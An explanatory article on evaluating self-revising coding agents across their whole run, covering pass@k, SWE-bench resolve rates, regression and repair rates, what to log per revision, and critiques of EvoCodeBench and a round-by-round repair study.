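# Evaluating self-evolving coding agents along their whole run, not only at the final submission

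## What a final score records and what it leaves out

A coding agent is a software system in which a large language model works on a programming task by opening files, editing them, running commands and reading the output. It typically writes a draft, then repeatedly tests and revises it before submitting a final version. Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that are marked automatically. Most coding benchmarks mark only the submitted version. A smaller and newer group of benchmarks and experiments also marks the earlier versions and adds up the resources the agent used to produce them.

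The agent's first draft is revision 0. Each time the agent replaces its current program with a new version, that counts as one revision, however many files it reads or commands it runs in between. The trajectory is the ordered record of all actions, code versions, test results and costs in the run. An endpoint score is any score that depends only on the last version.

Two papers did much to make revision common. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an output, criticise it and rewrite it for up to four rounds. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent test its own program and carry a written note about each failure into the next attempt. The main results table for code in each paper still compares only the last version with an unrevised answer.

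Researchers now often call agents of this kind "self-evolving", but they use the term in two senses. *EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it loosely, for an agent that refines its solution during a run. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it strictly, for an agent that keeps changes to itself and reuses them to do better later.

### Pass@1 and resolve rate

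The usual score for short, self-contained problems is pass@1, the chance that a single program from the model passes every test for its problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported it for HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independently drawn programs is correct. To estimate it, they drew n programs for each problem (n = 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k programs that contain no correct program. If 3 of 10 programs are correct, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The published figure is the average over all problems.

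Chen and colleagues wrote that real programming tasks "often involve iterations of approaches and bug fixes", and they approximated this by generating many programs for each problem and picking one that passes the tests. This raised the share of problems their best model solved from 37.7% with one program each to 77.5% with a hundred. But each program is generated independently, so the method can't show whether a model makes good use of a failed test. It also can't show whether a model breaks a program that worked, because no program replaces an earlier one.

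The usual score for work on real repositories is the resolve rate, which comes from *SWE-bench*. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, each with the change that the project's developers eventually accepted. The model gets the issue text and the codebase and produces a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The evaluator applies the patch and runs the tests. At least one "fail-to-pass" test, which failed before the developers' change and passed after it, checks whether the patch fixed the issue. A median of 51 further tests per issue check that existing behaviour still works. An issue counts as resolved if the patch applies and every test passes, and the resolve rate is the share of issues resolved.

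In 2023 the best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, models' scores rose from 40% to above 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a version with more reliable tasks. It also warns that as scores near the maximum, large gains in ability produce only small gains in score. The definition of success has changed much less. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey from November, still defines it as a patch that applies and passes the associated tests.

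The 51 further tests make the resolve rate sensitive to damage to the existing code, but not to damage the agent does to its own work during the run. Suppose an agent fixes the issue at revision 1, breaks the fix at revision 2 and submits. It scores zero, the same as an agent that never came close. If it instead restores the fix at revision 3 before submitting, it gets full marks, the same as an agent that fixed the issue once and stopped. An appendix to the SWE-bench paper sorts failed patches more finely, with labels such as "Partially Resolved" and "Regression", but these also describe only the final patch.

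### What the agent can see

Whether an agent can tell that its program is right depends on the tests available to it. The agent sees the results of visible tests while it works. These include examples in the task description, tests already in the repository, and tests the agent writes itself. The evaluator withholds hidden tests from the agent and uses them for scoring.

A program can pass the agent's own tests and fail the benchmark's, and how often this happens varies a lot between benchmarks. Shinn and colleagues' agent wrote up to six tests per problem and stopped revising once its program passed them. Of the programs that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. Revision raised GPT-4's final score from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP.

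An endpoint score can thus show that revision did harm overall, but it gives little information about how the individual programs changed. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4 solved 30 of 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust (60%) without revising, but only 26 (52%) when it had to revise with no tests to run. Shinn and colleagues blame harmful edits by an agent that couldn't tell whether its program was already correct, which is probably right. Still, the scores would be the same whether revision broke four programs and repaired none or broke ten and repaired six. In the first case the agent needs to learn to leave programs alone, while in the second it can repair code and might only need a way to check its work.

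Scores for each round help somewhat, and Madaan and colleagues report some outside their main table. On a task of making programs faster, the average score over three models was 22.0 for the first output, then 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 after one, two and three rounds. The first round therefore produced 5.0 of the 6.8 points gained. The later rounds presumably used more compute, since each prompt contains all the earlier outputs and feedback. But the 0.9-point rise in each later round could mean that a few programs improved, or that many improved while nearly as many got worse.

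### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Agents A and B work on the same ten problems for four rounds. Each agent drafts one program per problem in the first round and may revise any of them in each later round. An evaluator scores every version with hidden tests and doesn't show the agents the scores.

| Revision | A: correct now | A: ever correct | A: minutes so far | B: correct now | B: ever correct | B: minutes so far |
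| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 7 | 9 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 8 | 9 | 40 |

Both agents finish with 8 of 10 correct, so both have an endpoint score of 80%.

The current pass rate is the share of problems whose program is correct right after a given revision. It runs 50%, 70%, 80%, 80% for A and 80%, 90%, 70%, 80% for B. A's pass rate rose over the run, while B's ended where it began. Scoring the first draft as well as the last version would show this difference and require only one extra round of tests.

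The ever-passed rate is the share of problems for which at least one version so far was correct. B's rate reaches 90% at revision 1 and stays there. The rate can never fall, so reporting it alone hides any later losses. B is the stronger agent by this measure, but its user receives eight working programs, one fewer than B had at revision 1. The ever-passed rate after four versions resembles pass@4 because both credit any success in four tries, but pass@4 assumes independent draws, while each revision starts from the version before it.

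Solved-then-lost problems are those that an earlier version solved and the current one doesn't. Their number is the ever-correct count minus the current count. A never has any, while B has two at revision 2 and one at the end.

We can sometimes work out the rest from these totals. When B dropped from 9 to 7, the ever-correct count stayed at 9, so B had not solved the tenth problem, the only one that had never had a correct program. B therefore broke exactly two of its nine working programs. Its regression rate in that round, the probability that a revision turns a correct program into a wrong one, was 2 in 9.

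The last round is different because B could have gone from 7 to 8 in two ways. It may have repaired one of the two programs it had broken and left the working ones intact, or it may have repaired both and broken a third. The repair rate, the probability that a revision turns a wrong program into a correct one, is 1 in 3 in the first case and 2 in 3 in the second. Every number in the table is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a verdict for each problem at each revision.

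Cumulative agent cost is the total an agent has used up to a given revision. The table measures it in minutes, but it could also be measured in tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) or money. A used 22 minutes and B used 40. A's three revisions took 12 minutes and solved three more problems, or four minutes per problem. B's three revisions took 30 minutes and produced no net gain. Agent cost is separate from the time the finished programs take to run, since an agent can spend an hour writing a program that finishes in a millisecond.

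So far A looks like the better agent, but I'd say the table is less kind to A than that.

B leads by 8 to 5 at 10 minutes and by 9 to 8 at 20 minutes. A is ahead only at around 30 minutes, when B has broken two of its own programs. Stopping B after one revision would have left nine working programs at 20 minutes, more than A had at any point. B writes good first drafts but revises them poorly. To judge its revising fairly, we would also want to know how many problems it could have solved by spending the same 30 minutes on fresh drafts.

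Nobody watching B's run would have known to stop it, because the marks in the table come from hidden tests. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studies early stopping in real agents by scoring intermediate patches as well as final ones. A 22.8% cost saving still met the study's criterion after its authors audited the patches, but the audit weakened the evidence that agents can stop early without losing solved issues.

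A final score leaves out partial progress on programs that fail. Suppose A's two failing programs pass 19 and 18 of their 20 tests, and B's pass 2 and none. Both agents get zero for those problems, though A may be one small correction away from a perfect score. The simplest measure of partial progress is the fraction of tests passed. Chen and colleagues declined to use it, noting that earlier researchers had reported it only to reduce noise, when models solved almost nothing outright. Anthropic, however, recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. Both positions have merit, because a program that passes 19 of 20 tests may have a typo, or it may rest on an algorithm far too slow for the one large input in the twentieth test, in which case the agent has to start again. The fraction is most useful for following one program from revision to revision, because the tests stay the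 same.

Real runs can differ as much as the invented ones. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that resolved the same issue in pytest, a Python testing tool. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, took 10 steps with no failed action. OpenCode, running GLM-5, took 49 steps and repeatedly failed and recovered. Each run counts as one resolved issue. The agents differ in both the model and the software around it, so we can't tell from this case which difference made OpenCode's run longer.

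### What to log at each revision

An evaluator who wants these measures needs the following for every revision, revision 0 included:

- The code version, complete enough that someone else can run it later.
- The verdict of each test on each problem, with visible and hidden tests kept apart. The current pass rate, the ever-passed rate, lost problems, repairs and regressions all follow from the hidden-test verdicts.
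- The number of tests passed out of the total, for partial progress. The total matters because a program that crashes early may never reach most of the tests.
- The program's runtime, including whether it hit a time limit.
- The tokens the agent used and the clock time that passed. An agent that runs many model calls in parallel can be quick and expensive, so neither figure replaces the other.

Runtime should be recorded separately because a slow program and a wrong one fail for different reasons. On a set of competition-style problems, Chen and colleagues separately counted programs that gave no wrong answers but exceeded a three-second limit on some test. With 1,000 samples per problem, their model solved 25.0% of the introductory problems, or 27.8% if those slow programs are counted. An agent that turns a wrong program into a correct but slow one has made progress, even though the program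 is still scored as a failure.

Some of this is already recorded routinely. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a common format for agent logs, has fields at each step for the time, the agent's tool calls and their results, the tokens and the cost in dollars. Several widely used agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, produce logs in this format when run through Harbor. The format has no dedicated field for the code version or test verdicts, though evaluators can add extra fields. It is also organized by step, and a single revision may span many steps. An evaluator can therefore read costs almost directly from such a log but has to do some reconstruction to recover the sequence of programs.

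That reconstruction can go wrong. In some of the runs behind *Done, But Still Working*, the designated final patch was empty although the agent had changed files in the repository. The researchers replayed the agent's commands to recover the intermediate versions, and accepted the result only where the rebuilt final state matched the recorded one. An endpoint score also depends on which patch counts as the agent's answer. When the researchers tried a different rule for choosing it, the base agent's resolve rate fell by 3.4, 6.1 and 3.7 points on three sets of runs. On the last set, a fine-tuned agent's rate didn't change, so the rule alone shifted the gap between the two agents by 3.7 points.

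### When the last version is enough

Many people need only the final score. A buyer who pays a fixed price for a delivered patch and doesn't mind how long it takes has no reason to care whether the agent broke the code twice along the way. For that buyer, A and B are equally good, and the money for extra testing would be better spent on more tasks or on repeated runs of the same tasks, since an agent's results vary from run to run.

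A broader argument for endpoint scoring is that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers didn't think of. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls for complex tasks. This is a good argument against marking an agent down for reading files in an unexpected order, but it has much less force against the measures in the table. Running hidden tests on revision 1 grades what the agent had produced by then, without prescribing how it got there. Anthropic's own example of an evaluation for a coding agent tracks turns, tool calls, tokens and response times alongside the pass/fail tests.

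The final score is not enough for someone who has to pay for the rounds or decide how many to allow. If a buyer pays for B's work by the minute, the last two rounds make up half the bill and leave the buyer with one fewer working program.

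## EvoCodeBench: logging every submission to an online judge

Zhang and colleagues designed EvoCodeBench, which appeared in February 2026, to measure what each round of revision adds by having an outside judge mark every version. The benchmark uses LeetCode, a website where programmers practise on short algorithm problems. LeetCode's online judge runs each submitted program against hidden tests and returns a verdict. An agent that submits all its versions gets a verdict and a test count for each one, and a runtime for each one that passes. An unrelated benchmark from 2024, *EvoCodeBench: An Evolving Code Generation Benchmark with Domain-Specific Evaluations*, has the same name, but there the set of problems evolves.

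### The problems and the two agents

Zhang and colleagues collected the 3,822 problems that LeetCode offered at the time, with their examples, constraints and starter code. They tested on only 100 of them, covering a range of topics. They chose recent problems because models may have seen solutions to older ones in training. Some of the 100 may still be older, since a worked example in the appendix is problem 2289 and LeetCode's problem numbers run past 3,700. Each agent attempts the same 100 problems in Python, C++, Java, Go and Kotlin. Kotlin represents less common languages, which models have presumably seen less of.

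The single-pass agent sends the model the problem statement, any images and the starter code, and asks for reasoning and code in separate fields. It extracts the code by a fixed rule and submits it once.

The self-evolving agent starts the same way but can then revise its program up to three times, for up to four submissions per problem. Before each revision, it builds a new prompt from the problem, the previous program and the judge's feedback. For a wrong answer, the feedback includes the failing input and the expected output. For a program that crashes or doesn't compile, it includes the error message.

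The agent has two kinds of revision prompt. After a failed submission, it uses a bugfix prompt, which instructs the model to find the root cause, check edge cases and not assume that the original approach was right. After an accepted submission that performs below a threshold, it uses an optimization prompt. This includes the program's runtime and memory use, and the share of other submissions it beats on each, with instructions to write a version that is still correct but runs faster and, as a second priority, uses less memory.

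The loop ends after three rounds, when the model returns no usable answer, or when an accepted program beats more than 65% of submissions on both runtime and memory. The agent then hands in its best submission, which may not be its latest. It prefers accepted programs to failed ones, and among accepted programs it picks the one with the highest runtime rank, regardless of memory use. An agent could therefore keep revising until its memory rank passes 65% and still hand in an earlier version that uses more memory.

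Only the program changes during the loop. The agent carries nothing over from one problem to the next, so it is self-evolving only in the loose sense.

### The measures

The pass rate is the number of problems, out of 100, for which the program passes every test within the time and memory limits. Zhang and colleagues sort failures into seven kinds: wrong answers, compile errors, crashes, exceeded time limits, exceeded memory limits, model responses that never arrive, and responses with no usable code.

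Mean runtime, mean memory and the two ranks cover accepted programs only. *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* (2024) defines LeetCode's runtime rank as the share of submitted solutions that are slower than a given program, so a program with a rank of 90 is faster than 90% of them. The memory rank is the equivalent for memory use. Zhang and colleagues treat both ranks as comparisons with human programmers.

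Two further measures are meant to capture what a pass rate misses, but neither measures what its name suggests. Average passed cases is the number of tests a program passes before it fails. Cumulative runtime adds up runtimes across problems, with penalties for programs that hit the time limit.

### Results with and without revision

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with the single-pass agent but only one, Google's gemini-3-flash-preview, with both agents. Each cell below lists the single-pass figure first.

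| Language | Problems passed | Mean runtime (ms) | Mean memory (MB) | Runtime rank | Memory rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 79 → 87 | 1,376 → 1,269 | 56.6 → 59.1 | 73.3 → 70.3 | 36.6 → 42.2 |
| C++ | 84 → 99 | 266 → 143 | 168.9 → 148.4 | 68.0 → 89.0 | 59.2 → 73.1 |
| Java | 84 → 98 | 125 → 96 | 126.1 → 120.0 | 71.0 → 88.3 | 59.2 → 72.4 |
| Go | 82 → 95 | 139 → 112 | 22.0 → 18.4 | 76.2 → 81.5 | 63.5 → 67.9 |
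| Kotlin | 75 → 95 | 172 → 123 | 72.8 → 77.9 | 83.5 → 83.6 | 79.1 → 67.2 |

The number of accepted programs rose by 8 in Python and by 13 to 20 in the other languages. With revisions, Gemini also passed more problems than GPT-5.2 in all five languages, though GPT-5.2 had only one try. GPT-5.2 was the strongest single-pass model in four of the five. Mean runtime fell in every language, including by 7.8% in Python and 46.4% in C++. Memory use fell in three languages and rose in Python and Kotlin.

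The failure counts give some idea of what the agent repaired. Summed over the five languages, they are:

| Failure | Single-pass | Self-evolving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer | 50 | 20 |
| Compile error | 21 | 0 |
| Time limit exceeded | 9 | 5 |
| Crash | 6 | 1 |
| No usable code in the response | 6 | 0 |
| No response in time | 4 | 0 |
| Total, out of 500 | 96 | 26 |

Of the 70 failures that disappeared, 31 were compile errors, missing responses or unusable responses, so no program ran. These are probably the easiest failures to fix, since a compiler often identifies the faulty line. Another 30 were wrong answers.

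Zhang and colleagues conclude from the single-pass scores that models are less robust in less common languages, but that gap depends a good deal on giving the model only one try. Kotlin was Gemini's weakest language without revisions, with eight compile errors. With revisions, Kotlin had no compile errors and reached 95, and Python became the weakest language by eight problems.

The Python result is hard to explain. With revisions, Gemini solved 99 of the same problems in C++, so it could solve nearly all of them. But nine of its final Python programs gave wrong answers, compared with one in C++. Python programs run more slowly, but only three failed for exceeding the time limit. Chance may be part of the explanation. If the two agents' runs were independent, the Python gain is only about 1.5 standard errors, compared with 2.9 to 4.1 for the other languages.

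It is unclear whether the runs were independent. *Autogenesis* (Zhang, 2026), a later paper on a broader agent system by the benchmark's first author, Wentao Zhang, reprints the results. It describes the single-pass agent as using the initial solution without the revisions, which may mean that both agents worked from the same first drafts. If so, the self-evolving agent can't have lost any solved problem, because it keeps its best version, and the gains are the number of failing drafts it repaired over the whole run: 8 of 21 in Python, 15 of 16 in C++, 14 of 16 in Java, 13 of 18 in Go and 20 of 25 in Kotlin.

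### Curves over problems, not revisions

Zhang and colleagues publish curves of pass rate, cumulative runtime and rank, which they describe as trajectories within inference. But the horizontal axis is the number of problems attempted, so the point at 50 gives the result for the first 50 problems after the agent has finished with all of them. The curves don't show what happened between the first draft and the last version of any program.

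They also read the widening gap between the two cumulative-runtime curves as a sign of compounding gains, but any two running totals with different averages diverge. If one agent's programs take 1.0 seconds on average and another's take 0.7, the gap is 3 seconds after 10 problems and 30 seconds after 100, even if neither agent has improved. In the later paper, Zhang drops this reading and warns that these are not learning curves and that their shape depends on the order of the problems.

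The appendix has no numbers for each revision either. Zhang and colleagues say the agent records the full feedback in each round, so the pass rates after one, two and three revisions should be easy to compute. They print only three examples of repaired programs, and even these skip steps.

In one example, the task is to find the pair of numbers in a list with the largest product, among pairs whose binary forms have no 1 in the same position. The first draft, in C++, ran out of time after passing 106 of 762 tests. The printed revision passed all 762 and took 456 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues credit this to sorting the numbers and ending the search early. However, the printed revision is labeled as an optimization round, and the agent uses the optimization prompt only when the previous submission passed. An earlier revision must therefore have made the program pass, and the paper doesn't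 include it.

Sorting probably didn't fix the program, because the input shown with the failed verdict has only four small numbers, which leaves almost nothing to search. The first draft filled a table of about a million entries for every input, while the printed revision makes the table only as large as the numbers require.

The wrong-answer example has a similar gap. In the third round, the model criticises its previous program for repeatedly sorting a list of duplicates. The printed first draft never sorts such a list, so there must be an unpublished version between that draft and the third round.

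In the remaining example, a Kotlin program failed to compile because of an ambiguous import. The accepted version beats 33% of submissions on runtime and 17% on memory, far below the threshold, and the example lists three rounds. The agent may have needed all three to fix the import, or it may have fixed the import in the first round and then discarded two failed attempts to speed the program up.

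### One submission against several

The single-pass agent gets one submission per problem and the self-evolving agent gets up to four. Zhang reprints the same results but gives the limit as two revisions and three submissions. Perhaps one paper counts the first draft as a round and the other doesn't. Either way, some of the gain would have come from simply trying again. Ten of the 70 failures that disappeared were missing or unusable responses, and a second request might have fixed most of those without any feedback.

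A resampling baseline, in which the model submits several fresh programs, would separate the value of the feedback from the value of the extra tries. Neither paper has one for code, and Zhang acknowledges that the comparison mixes the two. Zhang did run such a control on science and mathematics questions, using GPT-4o with no outside feedback. A draft with two revisions was right on 54.0% of the science questions, compared with 53.0% for the best of three fresh answers, as picked by a model. On one set of competition problems, the revised answers did worse, at 10.0% against 14.4%. Revision should do better on LeetCode, where the judge gives the model new information, but the control is needed to measure how much better.

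The rule that keeps the best submission also means that the agent's reported pass rate counts any problem it passed at least once. If the first draft passes, an optimization round breaks it, and the next round fails to fix it, the agent hands in the first draft and scores a pass. This rule is sensible for someone with access to the judge, and the lost rounds waste only time and tokens. But it hides regressions where one would expect them, when the model has to rewrite working code. Zhang and colleagues say their logs make it possible to detect regressions, but they report no regression rate.

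The feedback is also better than most programmers get. The judge's verdict is final, so the agent always gets a definite answer on whether its program is correct. Shinn and colleagues' agent had only its own tests, which could not settle the question. EvoCodeBench therefore can't show how well an agent works without a definite answer.

The tests that decide the score are also not fully hidden. Each wrong answer can reveal one failing input and its expected output, and the next submission is run on the same tests. With hundreds of tests per problem, an agent could hardly pass by memorising two or three answers, but the score still measures how well it repairs a program against a fixed set of tests after seeing some of the failures. Zhang writes that the feedback doesn't expose hidden test cases, which is hard to reconcile with the failing inputs printed in the original paper.

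### What the runtime ranks measure

The self-evolving agent sees its runtime rank in the optimization prompt, decides when to stop revising partly based on that rank, and uses it to choose which accepted program to submit. Zhang and colleagues then report the rank as a result. The single-pass agent has none of these advantages, and its prompt doesn't ask for speed. We should therefore expect the self-evolving agent to rank higher, even if its model isn't especially good at revising code.

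Choosing by rank would inflate the score even if every version were equally fast. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) describes runtime measurements as inherently noisy, so the best of several measurements is partly luck. Suppose that an unchanged program's rank varies between submissions with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure). An agent that submits four equally fast programs and keeps the best-ranked one would then gain about 5 points on average over an agent that submits one, which is close to the reported gain of 5.3 points in Go.

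Other researchers control their timings more tightly. *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (2025) used LeetCode's rank to compare against other users, but timed each program separately and took the median of several runs. *PerfArena* (2026) ranks models by the speed and energy use of their code. Its measuring software times one program at a time, won't start while any processor core is more than 60% busy, and repeats each measurement seven times.

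The averages also cover different problems for each agent, because only accepted programs count. This may be why Python's average runtime rank fell from 73.3 to 70.3. If the 79 programs that passed without revision kept their average rank, eight new ones with an average rank of 41 would account for the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues noticed the same effect between models. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 11 C++ problems, yet its average runtime rank of 73 is above that of GPT-5.2, which solved 90. Zhang later calls for a comparison restricted to problems that both agents solved. The 2024 study of LeetCode solutions used a similar restriction, comparing two models only on problems for which each had produced more than five valid programs.

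Even so, the speed gain in C++ looks real. The 84 accepted single-pass programs took 22.3 seconds in total, and the self-evolving agent's 99 took 14.1 seconds. Solving more problems can only add to the total, so either some programs for problems already solved became much faster, or the single-pass program for the one problem the self-evolving agent failed had taken about eight seconds by itself, which seems unlikely.

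The C++ totals also help resolve a contradiction in the paper's appendix. Zhang and colleagues write in one part that the agent stops as soon as a program passes, and in another that it goes on optimizing until both ranks exceed 65%. If the agent had stopped at the first pass, it would have left most of the 84 programs as they were, and the total could hardly have fallen by a third. This drop and the optimization rounds in the printed examples suggest that the agent did continue after acceptance.

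The comparison with human programmers is weaker than it sounds because LeetCode ranks a program against whatever submissions it has for that problem and language. Zhang now cautions that this pool changes and is not a controlled human baseline. Some of the submissions may come from AI systems. The Kotlin pool may also be tiny, since the Kotlin ranks in the printed examples (16.67, 33.33, 66.67 and 100) are all multiples of one sixth of 100. In a pool of six, overtaking one more submission raises the rank by almost 17 points.

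### What cumulative runtime adds up

Cumulative runtime appears to be the running time of the finished programs, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as accumulated "solving time" and elsewhere mention "wall-clock solving time", which sounds like the time the agent needs to solve the problems. The plotted totals reach several hundred thousand. In milliseconds, the unit they use for program runtime, that is roughly ten minutes for 100 problems. Zhang reports about four minutes of agent time per coding task, so 100 problems would take the agent more than six hours.

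The comparison therefore leaves out agent cost. The later paper reports about 12 model steps per coding task and about $200 for all the coding experiments, but doesn't split these figures between the two agents.

The penalties make the measure even harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fastest accepted Python programs of the seven models, averaging 0.88 seconds, and its 42 accepted programs took 37 seconds in total. It also hit the time limit on 37 problems. With a hypothetical penalty of 10 seconds each, those failures would add 370 seconds, ten times the total for the accepted programs. The curve would then be little more than the number of time-limit failures multiplied by the penalty, which Zhang and colleagues don't state.

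It isn't clear which failures carry a penalty either. The caption to the curves mentions only time-limit violations, but the text also mentions penalties for compilation and execution failures. Zhang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek V3.2's steep curve to timeouts, although at most two of its programs in each language exceeded the time limit. Most of its failures were compile errors, crashes and unusable responses, so either these carry penalties too or the explanation is wrong.

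Gemini's accepted Python programs took 109 seconds in total without revisions and 110 seconds with them. The total rose because the self-evolving agent solved more problems. Any reduction in the Python curve must therefore come from fewer penalties.

### Average passed cases

Average passed cases is meant to show how far failing programs got. DeepSeek's Kotlin figure of 793.57 is the highest in the table, although DeepSeek solved only 7 Kotlin problems. Part of the trouble is that the measure is a raw count, so a program that passes 700 of 1,000 tests scores higher than one that passes all 100 tests of another problem.

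A more basic fault is that the averages seem to cover only accepted programs. DeepSeek's average multiplied by the number of problems it solved is a whole number to within rounding: 793.57 × 7 is 5,555 for Kotlin, 709.57 × 7 is 4,967 for Go, 605.82 × 11 is 6,664 for C++ and 481.45 × 11 is 5,296 for Java. This would be a strange coincidence if the averages included failed programs. An accepted program passes every test, so the measure would then be the average number of tests in the problems a model solved, and would not reflect partial progress. DeepSeek's Kotlin average would be high only because the seven problems it solved had many tests.

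This would also explain why the figure hardly changes when Gemini revises its programs. It stays between 739 and 761 in every language, because an agent that solves most of the 100 problems ends up near the average for the whole set. Zhang and colleagues take the small change as a sign that revision mostly turns partial solutions into complete ones. They also infer from the high values overall that many programs fail late, on corner cases. This measure can't support either claim, though both may be true.

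The judge reports the numbers needed to calculate a proper measure, the fraction of tests passed. In the printed examples, the C++ program that ran out of time passed 106 of 762 tests, or 14%, and the Kotlin program with the wrong answer passed 415 of 678, or 61%.

### Settings, successors and missing logs

Zhang and colleagues also give two different limits on response length, 65,536 tokens in the main text and 16,384 in the appendix. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning produces no code, and the agent would presumably log this as an unusable response. DeepSeek had at least 35 unusable responses in each language, which the authors attribute to poor compliance with the required format. Some of these could be truncated answers if the lower limit applied.

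Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests; *PerfArena* includes GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The problems may also be of little further use for comparing pass rates, because Gemini, with revisions, already solved 99 in C++ and 98 in Java, leaving stronger models almost no room to improve. The number of revisions needed could still distinguish agents.

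Calculating the missing rates would require the logs. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish all code and data once the paper was accepted. Zhang's later paper describes a narrower plan, which covers the general framework and aggregate results but leaves out the problem texts, problem identifiers and the record of each task. Under that plan, other researchers could not calculate these rates from the original runs or repeat the runs on the same 100 problems.

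## Counting repairs round by round on short programming problems

Zhang and colleagues logged every revision on EvoCodeBench but did not publish scores for each round. Two months later, in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) reported scores for each round on older and easier problems, the 164 in HumanEval and a cleaned-up set of 257 from MBPP. Arimbur tested seven models, ranging from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

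### One draft and up to four repairs

The model first receives a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and writes a draft. Arimbur's software runs the draft against the problem's tests. If every test passes, the problem counts as solved and the loop ends. Otherwise the model receives the description, its latest program and Python's error message, and writes a corrected version. It gets up to four repairs and never sees its earlier programs. All models ran at temperature 0, which makes them always pick the most likely next token.

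The table gives the share of problems solved so far, in percent, for four of the models.

| Problems | Model | Draft | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| HumanEval | Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| HumanEval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
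| MBPP | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| MBPP | Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 90.7 |
| MBPP | Qwen3 32B | 70.8 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| MBPP | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |

All seven models solved more problems with repairs than without, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, which Arimbur calls a universal improvement. No model could have got worse, because the loop never changes a program that has passed. The current pass rate and the ever-passed rate are therefore equal here, and the curves can't fall. To measure a regression rate, researchers have to make the agent revise working code.

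The gains shrink quickly, with the first two repair rounds producing 76% to 95% of the improvement from all four. Llama 3.3 70B had both the lowest share, 76% on HumanEval, and the highest, 95% on MBPP, so a stopping rule that suits one set of problems may not suit another.

Four repairs is also an arbitrary place to stop counting. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed ten, in six setups that cover writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. They used newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and again found that most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, but the setups differed a good deal. In a plain chat loop that wrote tests, the fourth repair raised the number of completed tasks by 12.7% and the fifth by 5.9%. In a code-writing tool that had the tests from the start, each repair after the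 first added less than 1%.

Models can also reach similar final scores by different routes. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging programs that run on graphics chips, separates drafting from repairing with a simple formula:

pass@k = pass@1 + (1 − pass@1) × debug rate

Here pass@k is the share of tasks solved within k successive attempts, not k independent draws, and the debug rate is the share of failed first attempts that the model later fixes. On HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B solves 82.9% of tasks on the first attempt and fixes 60.7% of the remaining 17.1%, which brings it to 93.3%. Llama 4 Maverick solves 87.2% on the first attempt and fixes 52.4% of the remaining 12.8%, which brings it to 93.9%. Their final scores differ by only one problem, but Maverick solves more tasks on the first attempt and the 70B model fixes a larger share of its failures.

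### Why the repair rate falls

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 28 failing drafts on HumanEval. The table gives its repair rate in each round, and the last column gives the combined rate for all seven models, which started with 229 failing drafts in total.

| Round | Still failing | Repaired | Repair rate | Repair rate, seven models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 34% |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 12% | 14% |
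| 3 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 4% |

The 70B model never solved the remaining 11 problems. Its rates are based on very few programs, and the rise in round 3 comes from one extra repair, but the pooled rates fall steadily.

The first repair round fixes the easiest failures and leaves the harder ones for later rounds, so this pattern does not by itself show that the models get worse at repairing as they go on. *Asuka-Bench* (2026), which tests agents over several rounds of refinement on 50 projects, similarly warns that a model that solves more in the first round has fewer failures left to repair, which can lower its later fix rates even if it is the better model.

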